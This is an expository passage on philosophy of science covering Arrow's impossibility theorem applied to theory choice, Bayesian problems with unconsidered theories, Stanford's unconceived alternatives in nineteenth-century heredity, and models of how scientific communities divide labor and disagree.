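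Other procedures avoid the circle but have different faults. One gives a theory two points for each criterion on which it ranks first and one point for each on which it ranks second. Suppose three theories rank A, B, C on three of Kuhn's five criteria (accuracy, consistency and scope) and B, A, C on the other two (simplicity and fruitfulness). Then A beats B by 8 points to 7. Now suppose somebody improves C, so that it passes A, but not B, on simplicity and fruitfulness. A and B are still in the same order on every criterion, but B now beats A by 7 points to 6.

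Arrow proved that every procedure has some such fault. Applied to theories, his conditions are:

1. The procedure gives an overall ranking whatever the rankings on the separate criteria (unrestricted domain).
2. If one theory is better than another on every criterion, it ranks higher overall (weak Pareto).
3. The overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
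4. No criterion is a "dictator", meaning that a theory which does better on that criterion always ranks higher overall (non-dictatorship).

If there are at least three theories, no procedure satisfies all four conditions. With only two criteria the proof is short. Suppose that A is more accurate than B but less simple, and that the procedure ranks A at least level with B. (If it ranks B higher, the same argument works with the two criteria exchanged.)

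1. Let accuracy rank the theories A, B, C, and let simplicity rank them B, C, A.
2. A ranks at least level with B, because the third condition says that C makes no difference.
3. B ranks above C, because it is better on both criteria.
4. So A ranks above C, although C is simpler.
5. By the third condition again, A must rank above C whenever A is more accurate and C is simpler.

The same steps, with the theories in different positions, extend this result to every pair. Accuracy always prevails, so it is a dictator.

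Okasha found the four conditions as reasonable for choosing theories as for voting. If he is right, scientists have a worse problem than Kuhn thought, because there is no acceptable way to combine their criteria.

One weak point is that the argument takes the rankings for granted, although Kuhn said the criteria are ambiguous. Okasha answers that an ambiguous criterion can be split, for instance into simplicity of calculation and economy of circles. This adds criteria, which makes them harder to combine.

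### Measuring more than the order

The theorem does not apply to a choice between two theories, because ranking them by a simple majority of the criteria meets all the conditions. Most of Kuhn's own examples are of this kind, but scientists often have more than two options. In the 1890s, astronomers trying to explain Mercury's motion could choose among an unseen planet, a ring of small bodies and Hall's change to the law of gravity.

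Another way out is to accept accuracy as a dictator and use the other criteria only to break ties. Okasha thinks this fails because real measurements contain errors. A complicated enough curve can pass through every data point, including the inaccurate ones, but it will then predict the next measurement badly.

He thinks the most promising way out is to use more information than the order of the theories. The Akaike criterion, a rule that statisticians use to choose between models, does this. Each model gets the score

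log-likelihood − k,

where the log-likelihood measures how well the model fits the data, and k is the number of quantities that one can adjust to make it fit. A straight line has two such quantities and a parabola has three. If the line has a log-likelihood of −20 and the parabola −19.5, their scores are −22 and −22.5, and the line wins. If the parabola's log-likelihood is −18, its score is −21, and the parabola wins. The parabola fits better and the line is simpler in both cases, so a procedure that uses only the order of the models can't distinguish them.

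Bayesian reasoning multiplies a theory's prior probability (how plausible it was before the evidence) by the probability that the theory gives to the evidence. A theory that started out half as plausible as its rival, but makes the evidence three times as probable, ends up more plausible.

Measuring each criterion more finely does not help by itself. The economist Amartya Sen showed that voters' preferences can be combined acceptably only if they can also be compared between people. Likewise, there must be some way to compare theories' gains on different criteria. A scientist might be able to say, for example, that one theory has 10% less scope than another but is 15% more accurate.

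It is hard to see where such percentages would come from for Ptolemy's and Copernicus's theories. Okasha allowed that scientists may only be able to rank the theories in choices on that scale. Jacob Stegenga, in a reply also titled *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, doubted that scientists often have richer information than this, and Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, saw little disagreement between them on this point. The Bayesian formula gives exact answers, but it needs prior probabilities, and scientists with different training may start with different ones. Stegenga noted that criteria such as simplicity plausibly help determine the priors, in which case the problem of weighing those criteria arises again in setting the priors.

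Boyer-Kassem (2026) makes a less demanding proposal in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*. A scientist grades every theory on every criterion using the same scale, such as Excellent, Very Good, Good and so on. He adapts a result about voting by Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki to show that infinitely many procedures then satisfy conditions much like Arrow's. His preferred procedure ranks theories by their middle grade and breaks ties using the grades on either side of it.

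He imagines an astronomer around 1600 who grades the two systems as follows.

| Criterion | Ptolemy | Copernicus |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good |
| Consistency | Good | Bad |
| Simplicity | Fair | Very Good |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both have a middle grade of Good. Ptolemy wins the tie because his other two grades are closer together. If the astronomer counts simplicity twice, Copernicus wins. The procedure gives a definite answer each time, but the answer depends on a weight the astronomer has to choose, which was Kuhn's point. Okasha had already noted that escaping Arrow's problem in this way leads back to Kuhn's problem, because many procedures are then acceptable.

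### Which rankings are possible?

In *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (2013), Michael Morreau rejects the first of Arrow's conditions. Voters could have had other preferences, so a voting system has to work for any preferences they might have. But if Copernicus's theory uses fewer circles than Ptolemy's, it could not have used more and still been the same theory. New data can change which theory is more accurate, but not which is simpler.

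Even accuracy cannot rank theories in every order. A straight line is a parabola with one quantity set to zero, so the best parabola always fits the data at least as well as the best line. Morreau built a small model of science with seven theories to show how much this matters. There are 47,293 ways to rank seven things, counting ties, so there are over 2.2 billion possible pairs of rankings on two criteria. At most 511 of these pairs can occur in his model.

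The later steps of the two-criterion proof need simplicity to rank the theories in several different orders. If simplicity always ranks them B, C, A, the other three conditions no longer conflict. A scientist could always put A last, because it is the most complicated, and rank B and C by accuracy. Researchers do much the same when they exclude models above a certain complexity and choose the most accurate of the rest.

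Okasha accepted the criticism of his first condition, but replied that Arrow-style results also hold for many restricted sets of rankings, so Morreau had not shown that theory choice escapes them. He reported a partial answer from the economist John Weymark for two criteria without ties, one of which always ranks the theories in the same order. Acceptable procedures exist in that case, but among any three theories, a single criterion decides the ranking of at least one pair, as accuracy does above for B and C. Okasha did not know whether this also holds when ties are possible.

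Morreau also found that the problem can return when scientists use one procedure for many different choices. Suppose the procedure must give the same verdict on any two pairs of theories that the criteria compare in the same way. If the theories are varied enough, every such procedure either lets one criterion always overrule the others or sometimes fails to rank a theory above a rival that is worse on every criterion. Morreau constructed an example with twelve theories, but left open whether real theories vary this much. Scientists can avoid the result by giving simplicity a different weight in ecology than in physics, and he sees nothing unscientific in that.

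Bradley (2013), in *Rational theory choice*, replies more generally that Okasha asked too much of rationality, and argues that a more careful account of what it requires avoids Okasha's conclusion. For instance, one can reasonably reject a theory that does worse than a rival on every criterion without ranking the theories that remain.

### One mind and many

Okasha treats criteria as the voters, so a scientist who works alone has the same problem as a community. Kenneth May, whose work Morreau cites, found it in individuals in 1954. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. One partner was the most intelligent, one the best looking and one the richest, and their rankings on the three qualities followed the same pattern as theories A, B and C in the table above. Seventeen students made choices that formed a circle, as they would if they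 always chose the partner who was better on two of the three qualities.

Students' choices between imaginary spouses are weak evidence about how physicists choose between frameworks. But the result shows that a person can have a clear preference between any two options and still have no overall favourite. The other students' preferences were not circular, so a person can also avoid the problem, for example by giving one quality more weight.

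Each scientist in a community has to combine the criteria, and the community has to combine the scientists' judgments. Boyer-Kassem shows that the order of these steps can matter. Suppose three scientists grade a theory on three criteria, with all scientists and criteria counting equally.

| Criterion | Scientist 1 | Scientist 2 | Scientist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Good | Good | Fair |
| Simplicity | Good | Fair | Fair |
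| Scope | Fair | Good | Fair |

If each scientist first takes the middle of his own three grades, the results are Good, Good and Fair, so the theory's overall grade is Good. If the community first takes the middle grade for each criterion, the results are Good, Fair and Fair, so the overall grade is Fair. A rival theory whose grades are the same table with the rows and columns exchanged gets Fair by the first method and Good by the second. So even if a committee's members accepted all eighteen grades, which theory the committee preferred would depend on which grades it combined first.

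## Can a reasoner find a theory it has never considered?

Kuhn's criteria, Lakatos's test of progress and Bayes' rule can all help a scientist choose between theories that somebody has already proposed. If the true theory is not among them, a reasoner can apply any of these methods correctly and still end up with a false one. This is clearest with Bayes' rule, because it gives the reasoner's confidence as a number.

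### Eighty heads in a hundred tosses

Suppose a reasoner gives each of his hypotheses a probability. When he learns some evidence E, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of a hypothesis H:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior probability of H, and P(E | H) is the probability that H gives to the evidence. Dividing by P(E), the average of P(E | H) over all his hypotheses weighted by their priors, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this update conditioning. It only moves probability within his hypothesis space, the set of hypotheses to which he gives some probability. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero, and one he has never thought of has no probability to update.

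Say that he is studying a coin and considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads with probability 0.3 on each toss or with probability 0.5. He thinks them equally likely. He then tosses the coin 100 times and gets 80 heads. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.5 by 0.5/0.3, or 5/3, and each tail multiplies them by 0.5/0.7, or 5/7. The final odds are

(5/3)⁸⁰ × (5/7)²⁰ ≈ 7 × 10¹⁴

to 1 that the coin is fair. But a fair coin would give 80 or more heads only about 6 times in 10¹⁰ such experiments. The reasoner has done his sums correctly and is all but certain of a false theory. The tosses count heavily against both hypotheses, but they count more heavily against 0.3, and conditioning uses only the difference.

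He can discover the problem by checking how well his hypotheses as a whole fit the data. A fair coin gives an average of 50 heads in 100 tosses, with a standard deviation of 5, so 80 heads is six standard deviations above the average. The other hypothesis fits even worse. This is an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, and he can notice it only because his hypotheses make predictions precise enough for the data to contradict.

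Such a check has limits. Any sequence of 100 tosses has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if the coin is fair, so a low probability alone is not a warning. The reasoner has to choose a feature to check. Counting heads exposes this coin, but it would miss one that alternated perfectly between heads and tails. Someone who had never imagined that one toss might affect the next would have little reason to look for such a pattern. A failed check also doesn't show which theory is right. The coin might land heads 80% of the time, or whoever wrote down the results might have skipped most of the tails.

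### A theory that arrives late

Now suppose a friend proposes 0.8. The 80 heads are about 230 million times as probable on this hypothesis as on 0.5. But conditioning cannot give the new hypothesis any probability, because the reasoner's two original hypotheses already share all of it. The American philosopher John Earman discussed this "problem of new theories" in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992).

The philosopher Clark Glymour raised a closely related problem in 1980. Once a reasoner is certain of some evidence E, P(E) is 1 and P(E | H) is 1 for every hypothesis H that has nonzero probability, so conditioning on E again changes nothing. The anomalous precession of Mercury's orbit was already known when Einstein explained it, so on this account it should not have raised the probability of general relativity. Yet physicists regarded it as strong support.

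The philosopher Daniel Garber suggested in 1983 that in such cases people learn that the new theory implies the old evidence. This reasonably describes what Einstein learned when he finished his calculation. But as Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) point out in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, solutions of this kind assume that the new theory is already in the space of theories being considered, and do not explain how it got there.

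### Keeping some probability back

The obvious way to allow for unconsidered theories is to add "something else" to the list of hypotheses and give it some probability in advance. The American statistician Leonard Savage defended this idea in a discussion published in 1962, which Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reproduces. Savage admitted that nobody can list every hypothesis. Even for a question like "What is the melting point of californium?", a list of temperatures would leave out some possibilities, because the metal might turn straight into vapour or soften gradually like glass. But he thought that "something else" could complete any list, and that its probability would usually be very small.

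George Barnard, a British statistician, asked how likely a penny is to land heads if the true hypothesis is "something else". Nobody knows, and without that probability a reasoner cannot apply Bayes' rule.

Suppose the reasoner in the coin example had reserved 1% of his probability for "something else" and split the rest equally between a 0.3 and a 0.5 chance of heads. If "something else" means that the coin has some other fixed bias, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, then the chance of exactly 80 heads in 100 tosses is 1 in 101. For a fair coin it is about 4 in 10¹⁰, so "something else" ends up favored over the fair coin by about 470,000 to 1. This good result depends on his assumptions that the coin has a fixed bias and that the tosses are independent. He has added a third theory to his list, and the list still leaves out a coin that alternates between heads and tails.

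Another British statistician, Dennis Lindley, told Barnard that he did not need the number. Barnard could call the probability of all other hypotheses ε and state the rest on the condition that nothing new turned up. Barnard replied that ε could be anything up to 1, and that the "choice of letter has an emotional significance." He also objected that such probabilities are not comparable from one case to another. Two people might each conclude that their penny has a one-third chance of being fair after considering different alternatives, and they would have no reason to act alike. Lindley said he would bet at 2 to 1 in either case. Barnard answered that this would make sense only if Lindley knew the true hypothesis was on the list.

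Barnard seems to have been right about this. Lindley's probabilities are useful for comparing the hypotheses on one list, but a bet on the coin depends on how the coin actually behaves, and the true hypothesis may not be on the list.

The philosopher Abner Shimony also wanted scientists to allow for theories they had not thought of, but he suggested in 1970 that they should not assign a numerical probability to this "catch-all" hypothesis. When a new theory appears, it takes its probability from the catch-all. Doctors do something similar when they learn of a new disease. A possible cause of the patient's symptoms that was part of the catch-all becomes a separate hypothesis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* describes.

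Earman called this "shaving off" and doubted that it would work for long. If the catch-all starts with a probability of 0.1 and every new theory is given half of what is left, the tenth theory starts with about 1 in 10,000, only because it came tenth. He also thought that shaving off was a poor description of a scientific revolution, in which the new theory is radically unlike the old ones.

Steele and Stefánsson raise a more basic objection in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021). The catch-all is supposed to cover every possibility the reasoner has not listed. To understand it, he would need some grasp of the complete set of possibilities, so that he could subtract his own list, and he lacks that grasp. People also don't always suspect that they have left something out, so a general account of reasoning should not assume that they do.

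They do allow a more modest version, a placeholder for whatever a person thinks she may have missed. People often know when to expect surprises even though they cannot say what the surprises will be. For example, nobody can name the unforeseen consequences of cooling the earth by reflecting sunlight, but the history of new technologies gives good reason to expect some. This seems a fair compromise, since a physicist can sensibly say that his theories are probably not final without claiming to understand what "all the others" are.

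### Rules for adding a theory

A reasoner can reserve some probability for theories it hasn't considered, but when a new theory appears, conditioning doesn't determine how much probability to give it or how to adjust the probabilities of the others.

Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a rule to supplement Bayes' rule. Most of the time, the reasoner leaves out the catch-all and treats his probabilities as conditional on one of his theories being true. When somebody proposes a new theory, he brings back the catch-all with an unknown prior, represented by a letter, and takes the new theory's prior from it. He then recalculates as though the new theory had been on the list from the start. The ratios between the old theories' probabilities stay the same, and the unknown prior cancels out of every comparison.

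For the coin, he might decide that 0.8 was as plausible beforehand as each of the others. The odds for 0.5 against 0.3 are still 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1, but 0.8 now beats 0.5 by 230 million to 1. Even if he had thought 0.8 a million times less plausible, it would still beat 0.5 by about 230 to 1. So the old tosses do support the new theory, which answers Glymour, and 0.5 goes from near certainty to near impossibility without another toss. Earman's worry about the shrinking reserve also disappears, because the reserve never had a definite size. In return, the reasoner can no longer say how probable any theory is outright, only which of the theories he has thought of is doing best.

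Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests five dishes at a restaurant. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five test strips come out positive. The probability of this is 1 in 10¹⁰ if the kitchen takes precautions and about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵) if it doesn't. It then occurs to her that the strips may have been contaminated, which would make five positives certain. The new theory also changes what she takes her evidence to be, from five infected dishes to five positive strips. Wenmackers and Romeijn can describe both the old and new theories because both make predictions about the strips. They leave aside cases where a new theory changes the set of possible observations itself, which are more radical and probably closer to what Kuhn had in mind.

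Their rule also has a technical flaw. If the true hypothesis is in an ordinary Bayesian's space from the start, his predictions will eventually match it. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that a reasoner who keeps adding theories by Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule loses this guarantee, because people can keep proposing false theories made to fit data already seen. After the 100 tosses, for instance, somebody could propose that the coin was bound to land in exactly the order it did. This theory gives the data a probability of 1, compared with 8 × 10⁻³¹ for a fair coin. The next few tosses will probably refute it, but by then somebody can propose another theory that fits those too.

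The paper restores a version of the guarantee by giving new theories no credit for fitting old data. A new theory takes over the probability that the reasoner had already given those data. This blocks theories made to fit the data, but under the same rule general relativity would have earned no credit for explaining Mercury's motion. A rule based only on fit to past data cannot distinguish Einstein's calculation from a theory built around the answer. The reasoner can still distinguish them by giving the second a very low prior, but then the distinction depends entirely on the prior.

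The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø (2013) have a similar rule for decision-makers who become aware of new possibilities, which they call Reverse Bayesianism. If A and B cannot both be true, the ratio of their probabilities should be the same after the discovery as before:

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B),

where P₊ is the probability after the reasoner's awareness has grown. Steele and Stefánsson argue that this cannot be a general requirement of rationality. Before Einstein, physicists could already ask whether the measured speed of light would depend on how fast the observer was moving. Once they heard of special relativity and accepted it, they changed their minds about how likely this was, and it was reasonable for them to do so.

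Defenders of the rule can reply that physicists first became aware of the theory, which did not change their old ratios, and then came to believe it. Steele and Stefánsson find the second step hard to motivate, but the reply is reasonable in this case, since people did hear of relativity before they accepted it.

A coin example by the philosopher Anna Mahtani is harder to answer. You know that a British ten-pence coin is fair, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion, so you give heads, tails and lion a probability of 0.5 each. Then you learn that some ten-pence coins show Stonehenge instead. If the ratios of heads to tails and of heads to lion must both stay at 1, tails and lion remain equally probable and Stonehenge gets probability 0. The sensible response is to leave heads and tails at 0.5 and move some of the lion's probability to Stonehenge. If Stonehenge gets 0.1, the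 lion falls to 0.4.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that the ratios between old probabilities stay fixed only when the discovery has no bearing on the propositions in question, and that no formula determines when this is so. They accept that keeping the ratios fixed may be defensible in the narrower setting Wenmackers and Romeijn had in mind, where the theories on the list are mutually exclusive.

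Keeping probability back makes room for a new theory, and the rules for extending the space determine what to believe once somebody has proposed one, but neither repair helps anyone think of it. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge this and treat the decision to introduce a new theory as happening outside their model. They remark that it usually happens when the evidence is very improbable on every theory in the list, as with the 80 heads. But the friend who suggested 0.8 got the idea from knowing about coins, not from the formalism.

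### A list of every computable theory

One could avoid the problem by starting with a list that leaves nothing out. The American researcher Ray Solomonoff described such a list in 1964. Each hypothesis is a computer program that calculates the probability of whatever comes next. A program that is L bits long gets a prior weight of

2⁻ᴸ,

so each extra bit halves its weight. Any theory whose predictions a computer could work out is somewhere on the list, including general relativity and every bias the coin could have that a program can calculate. If the program for 0.8 were 20 bits longer than the program for a fair coin, it would start about a million times less probable, and the 80 heads would still put it ahead by more than 200 to 1. Solomonoff later proved that if the data come from any computable source, the total expected error of his predictions stays below a fixed limit, however long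 the data go on. The length of the shortest program for that source sets the limit.

A reasoner of this kind is like the learner in Fodor's argument, who can already express everything he will ever learn. He never needs to extend his space of hypotheses, so the problem of new theories doesn't arise.

However, no computer can carry out the calculation, because some programs run for ever without giving an answer and no general method can identify them all. Running more programs for longer gets closer to the right probabilities, but there is no way to know how close. There are also a great many programs, about 10³⁰ of them at a length of only 100 bits, or about 12 characters of text.

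Hilary Putnam had already found, in 1963, an argument that no such method could succeed completely while remaining computable. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take any predictor that a computer can run and that gives a probability for heads on the next toss.
2. Construct a sequence by making the next toss tails whenever the predictor gives heads a probability of one half or more, and heads whenever it gives less.
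3. A computer can produce this sequence, because it only has to run the predictor and do the opposite.
4. The predictor never gives the actual result more than an even chance, however many tosses it has seen.
5. A Bayesian who had given the sequence any prior probability at all would eventually predict it with near certainty. So the predictor must have left it out.

Every reasoner that a computer can run therefore leaves out some computable hypothesis, so nobody can follow the instruction to "include everything". This does not show that the reasoner leaves out anything important, because the omitted sequence was designed to defeat it.

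Solomonoff's method also depends on the programming language, because a theory that is short in one language may be long in another. If a translator between the two languages takes c bits to write, the lengths differ by at most about c bits, so the priors differ by a factor of at most about 2ᶜ. People often find this reassuring because c is fixed while the data keep growing. This is reassuring for coins, since a hundred tosses like these give about 28 bits of evidence for 0.8 over 0.5, and some 3,600 tosses would overcome a prior disadvantage of 1,000 bits.

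It is less reassuring for theories that are judged on a few facts. Mercury's extra motion was one number. If a rival theory gave equal probability to a hundred possible values, a theory that predicted the right one would gain a factor of 100 over it, or less than 7 bits. A physicist in 1900 who designed a programming language would probably have given short commands to the operations he used every day, which came from Newton's mechanics. If the geometry of curved space took even a few dozen extra bits to describe in that language, they would have outweighed the evidence from Mercury. So his training could affect the result even though his list of theories was complete.

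Also, a reasoner who has a theory on a list has considered it only in a weak sense. The reasoner still has to find the right entry and work out what it predicts, which takes about as much searching as starting without a list.

### What Darwin did not consider

Scientists do not work from a list of all programs, so the practical question is how often they miss a theory that their evidence supports. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford looked for the answer in the history of biology. He examined a common kind of argument in which scientists rule out every explanation they can think of except one, then accept that one. The argument fails if the true explanation was not among those they thought of, as happened in the coin example.

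Stanford's main cases are three nineteenth-century theories of heredity. In 1868 Charles Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which he called gemmules, and that these collect in the reproductive organs and grow into the corresponding parts of the offspring. On this theory, which he named pangenesis, a child has its mother's nose because her nose gave off particles that grew into a similar one.

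Parents and children could also resemble each other because the same hereditary material builds them both, passing from one generation to the next without coming from the body parts it shapes, such as the nose. Stanford argued that Darwin never thought of this idea, rather than considering and rejecting it.

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, did think of it. He had tested pangenesis by transfusing blood between rabbits of different colours and breeding from them, but the transfusions had no clear effect on the young. By 1875 he was proposing that each fertilised egg contains a stock of hereditary material, part of which develops into the body while the rest passes to the next generation. He sent his essay to Darwin, who replied that it was extremely difficult to understand and that he could only guess here and there at where they differed. The letter is useful evidence because it shows that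 Darwin had trouble grasping the idea even with a written account in front of him, whereas silence alone can't show that an idea never occurred to someone.

August Weismann, a German biologist, also held that hereditary material passes directly from one generation to the next. To explain why some cells become muscle and others nerve, he supposed that the material divides up as the body grows, until each cell has only the particles it needs. He also supposed that directing the cell uses up these particles. According to Stanford, he did not consider that hereditary material might direct a cell without being used up. Biologists now believe that nearly every cell keeps a full set of genes and uses some of them.

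Stanford concluded from cases like these that able scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when their evidence supported very different theories, not yet conceived, just as well. He inferred that scientists today are probably in the same position, at least with theories about things far removed from observation. Earlier philosophers had argued from the number of successful theories that turned out to be false. Stanford's argument concerns the people who devise theories, so it would still apply if today's theories were much more successful than Darwin's.

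The claim that the evidence supported the alternatives "just as well" is open to question. Darwin believed many reports that changes acquired during life pass to the offspring, though Galton was more doubtful. Pangenesis explains such inheritance easily, since altered parts would give off altered particles, but a stock of material that bypasses the body does not. The alternative therefore fit the evidence, as Darwin saw it, somewhat less well. Stanford's point still holds because Darwin never compared the two, but this case supports it less clearly than the general statement suggests.

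Critics have also objected that nineteenth-century biology is a poor guide to present-day science. There are far more scientists now, with better instruments and more systematic methods, so they should be less likely to overlook a serious alternative. Stanford replied in a 2015 paper on conservatism in science that other changes have had the opposite effect. Darwin had private means and answered to nobody for his choice of problem. Modern scientists depend on professional training, on grants that their peers must approve, and on large projects planned years ahead, all of which discourage work on ideas that contradict what their field accepts. They may well be worse than Darwin at looking for new theories, even if they are better at testing the ones they have.

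Neither side can support its view by counting the alternatives that scientists are missing now. Historians can count the ones missed in 1868 because others have thought of them since. At most, one can ask how well people know the range of possibilities in a given field. They know it quite well for a coin, because they have long experience of coins and of how people cheat with them. In 1868 no one had comparable experience of what hereditary material might be like.

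## Does a community need members who disagree?

Two people who think differently can consider more theories than either would alone. Francis Galton, for example, thought of an explanation of heredity that Darwin had missed. Kuhn valued disagreement among scientists because he thought it kept them from all backing the same theory at once.

### Why Kuhn did not want an algorithm

Kuhn argued in his 1970 replies to critics, and again in the 1977 essay that named his five criteria, that a scientific community needs members who disagree. A new theory usually has serious problems when it first appears. Some scientists have to work on it for years before anyone can tell how good it is, and others have to keep improving the old theory so that the comparison is fair.

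If all scientists instead chose theories by one algorithm, the same evidence would lead them all to switch theories at the same time. If the algorithm accepted new theories easily, scientists would move from one attractive idea to the next without developing the old theory enough to match the new one. If it set a high standard, nobody would develop a new theory far enough to meet it. Because real scientists weigh the criteria differently, a few take up a new theory early while the rest stay with the old one. Kuhn described this as a way of spreading risk.

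In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) turned Kuhn's argument into a mathematical problem. He imagined that at noon on 23 April 1787 one of Lavoisier's experiments lowered the probability of the phlogiston theory from 0.51 to 0.49. If every chemist had followed the evidence, all of them would have supported phlogiston that morning and opposed it as soon as the news reached them. Kitcher thought that anyone in charge of those chemists would want some to be slower to see the merits of the new theory.

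Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists had apparently rigorous arguments that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory that the continents had moved. Kitcher argued that geology was better off for this, even if du Toit was being unreasonable.

One could reply that du Toit did not have to believe the theory to work on it, so scientists could agree about the evidence and still divide the work. Kitcher considered this, but pointed out that someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false, unless she considers what everyone else is working on.

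### One hundred chemists and a molecule

Kitcher's main model concerns methods, which are easier to handle than theories. Chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs, or they can guess and build models out of something like a construction toy. If n chemists use a method, its chance of success is

p(1 − e⁻ᵏⁿ),

where p is the chance that it would succeed with unlimited workers and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumed, to simplify the algebra, that the two methods cannot both succeed.

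Suppose there are 100 chemists, that p is 0.6 for photographs and 0.3 for models, and that k is 1/20 for both.

| Using photographs | Building models | Chance that the community succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.78 |
| 57 | 43 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.83 |

When everybody uses photographs, the hundredth chemist adds only about 0.0002 to the chance of success. If he built models instead, he would add about 0.015, or seventy times as much. It pays to keep moving people until one more chemist would add the same to either method. With N chemists in all, Kitcher's formula for the best number on the more promising method is

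n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

which here is (5 + 0.69) / 0.1, or about 57. The exact split matters little, since an even one does almost as well. The size of the community matters more. Ten chemists should all use photographs, because each of them still adds a good deal to the better method.

If each chemist chooses the method with the better prospects, they all choose photographs, and the community has a 0.60 chance of success. If they instead drew lots, with 57 slips for photographs and 43 for models, the chance would rise to 0.83 without anyone having to disagree. They could also do this without meeting. If each of them privately chose photographs with probability 0.57, the average chance of success would still round to 0.83. Kuhn was right that a community does badly if everyone acts on the same judgment in the same way. Differences of judgment can prevent this, but so can a shared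 algorithm that includes a lottery.

Kitcher extended the argument to theories. Suppose that one of two rivals is true, with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. If all scientists work on the likelier theory, the community gains some value u₁ if it is true and loses as much if it is false, so the expected gain is 0.10u₁. If they divide, they gain a smaller value u₂ provided that the true theory overcomes its anomalies, which happens with probability p. Dividing is better if

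p × u₂ > 0.10u₁.

If u₂ is half of u₁, it is enough for the true theory to have a better than 20% chance of overcoming its problems. Kitcher assumed that only a true theory can overcome all its problems, and he called this assumption very optimistic. Newton's theory overcame its difficulties with the moon in 1750 and with Uranus in 1846, but physicists still replaced it.

### Prizes instead of lots

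Few scientists would let a lottery assign them to the method they thought was worse, but Kitcher showed that ambition could also divide them between methods. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins a famous prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the one who finds it. If all 100 chemists use photographs, each has about a 0.6% chance of the prize. The first to switch to models has about a 1.5% chance. Others follow until 72 are using photographs and 28 are building models, when nobody can gain by switching. The community's chance of success is then 0.81, although no chemist was trying to improve it.

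This can fail if a method needs many workers before it makes progress. Suppose, using Kitcher's other formula, that the first few workers add very little and that a method reaches its full chance of success with 30. A chemist who switches alone to building models has about a 0.1% chance of the prize, so nobody switches. But if a team of eight switches together, each member's chance is about 0.66%, slightly more than before. Others then gain by joining, until 33 are building models and the community's chance reaches 0.90. Kitcher concluded that a community can benefit from laboratory directors who decide what their teams work on.

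Scientists usually give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and none to people who were about to make it. In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Strevens explained this "priority rule" as a way of distributing researchers among programmes for the benefit of society. Finding the structure of a molecule a second time adds little, so he argued that it is efficient to reward only the first success. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), he examined ways in which the rule can fail to distribute researchers well.

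These models assume that everyone can recognise a correct answer. If published results are often wrong, somebody has to repeat the experiments, and the priority rule gives no credit for that. Romero criticised Kitcher's and Strevens's defence of the rule for this reason. Another objection is that each scientist would have to know how many others are working on each method. Kitcher replied that scientists have a rough sense of which methods are crowded, and that his exact probabilities idealise this sense. That is plausible for chemists working on one molecule, but less so for scientists in a large field.

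### Can scientists share results too quickly?

Two bacteriologists proposed in 1875 that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. At about the same time, others suggested that the cause was excess acid, and researchers investigated both ideas for decades. In 1954, Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, examined samples from over 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers dropped the bacterial theory. But Palmer had used a stain that does not show the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* well. Robin Warren saw it in a human stomach in 1979, and in 2005 he and Barry Marshall received a Nobel Prize for showing that it was the main cause of ulcers.

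In models published in 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied how a community can drop a good theory too soon. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) explains the 2007 model with doctors who have an old drug that cures half of their patients and a new one that might be slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random degree of confidence in the new drug. In every round she gives her patients whichever drug she thinks is better, then uses Bayes' rule to update her confidence from her own results and those of the doctors she is in contact with. If the new drug is better but all the doctors go back to the old one, they get no more evidence about the new drug and cannot discover their mistake.

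In Zollman's simulations the new drug cured 50.1% of patients. A doctor who gives it to 1,000 people has about a 46% chance of seeing it cure fewer than half of them. When every doctor sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to abandon the new drug at once. When the doctors are arranged in a ring and each sees only her own results and her two neighbours', somebody usually keeps testing it. Zollman found that doctors in the ring took longer to agree but were more often right.

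He also found that stubbornness could replace isolation. If doctors begin with very strong opinions, a few bad rounds do not change their minds, so it is best for everyone to see all the results. But doctors who were both stubborn and poorly connected often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds. Zollman concluded that a community needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for a fair test and then ends. *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning* has a similar result for people who favour evidence that fits what they already believe. Groups with a moderate amount of this bias did better than groups with none.

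Rosenstock and her colleagues ran the 2007 model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new drug cured 51% of patients, and gone at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and a cure rate of 50.1%, the fully connected group was right 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the ring was always right but took 1,977. They concluded that limiting communication helps only when the problem is made hard by having few researchers, little data in each round, or almost no difference between the theories. Even then, they thought there were better remedies, such as having researchers keep exploring both options or requiring more data before anyone settles a question.

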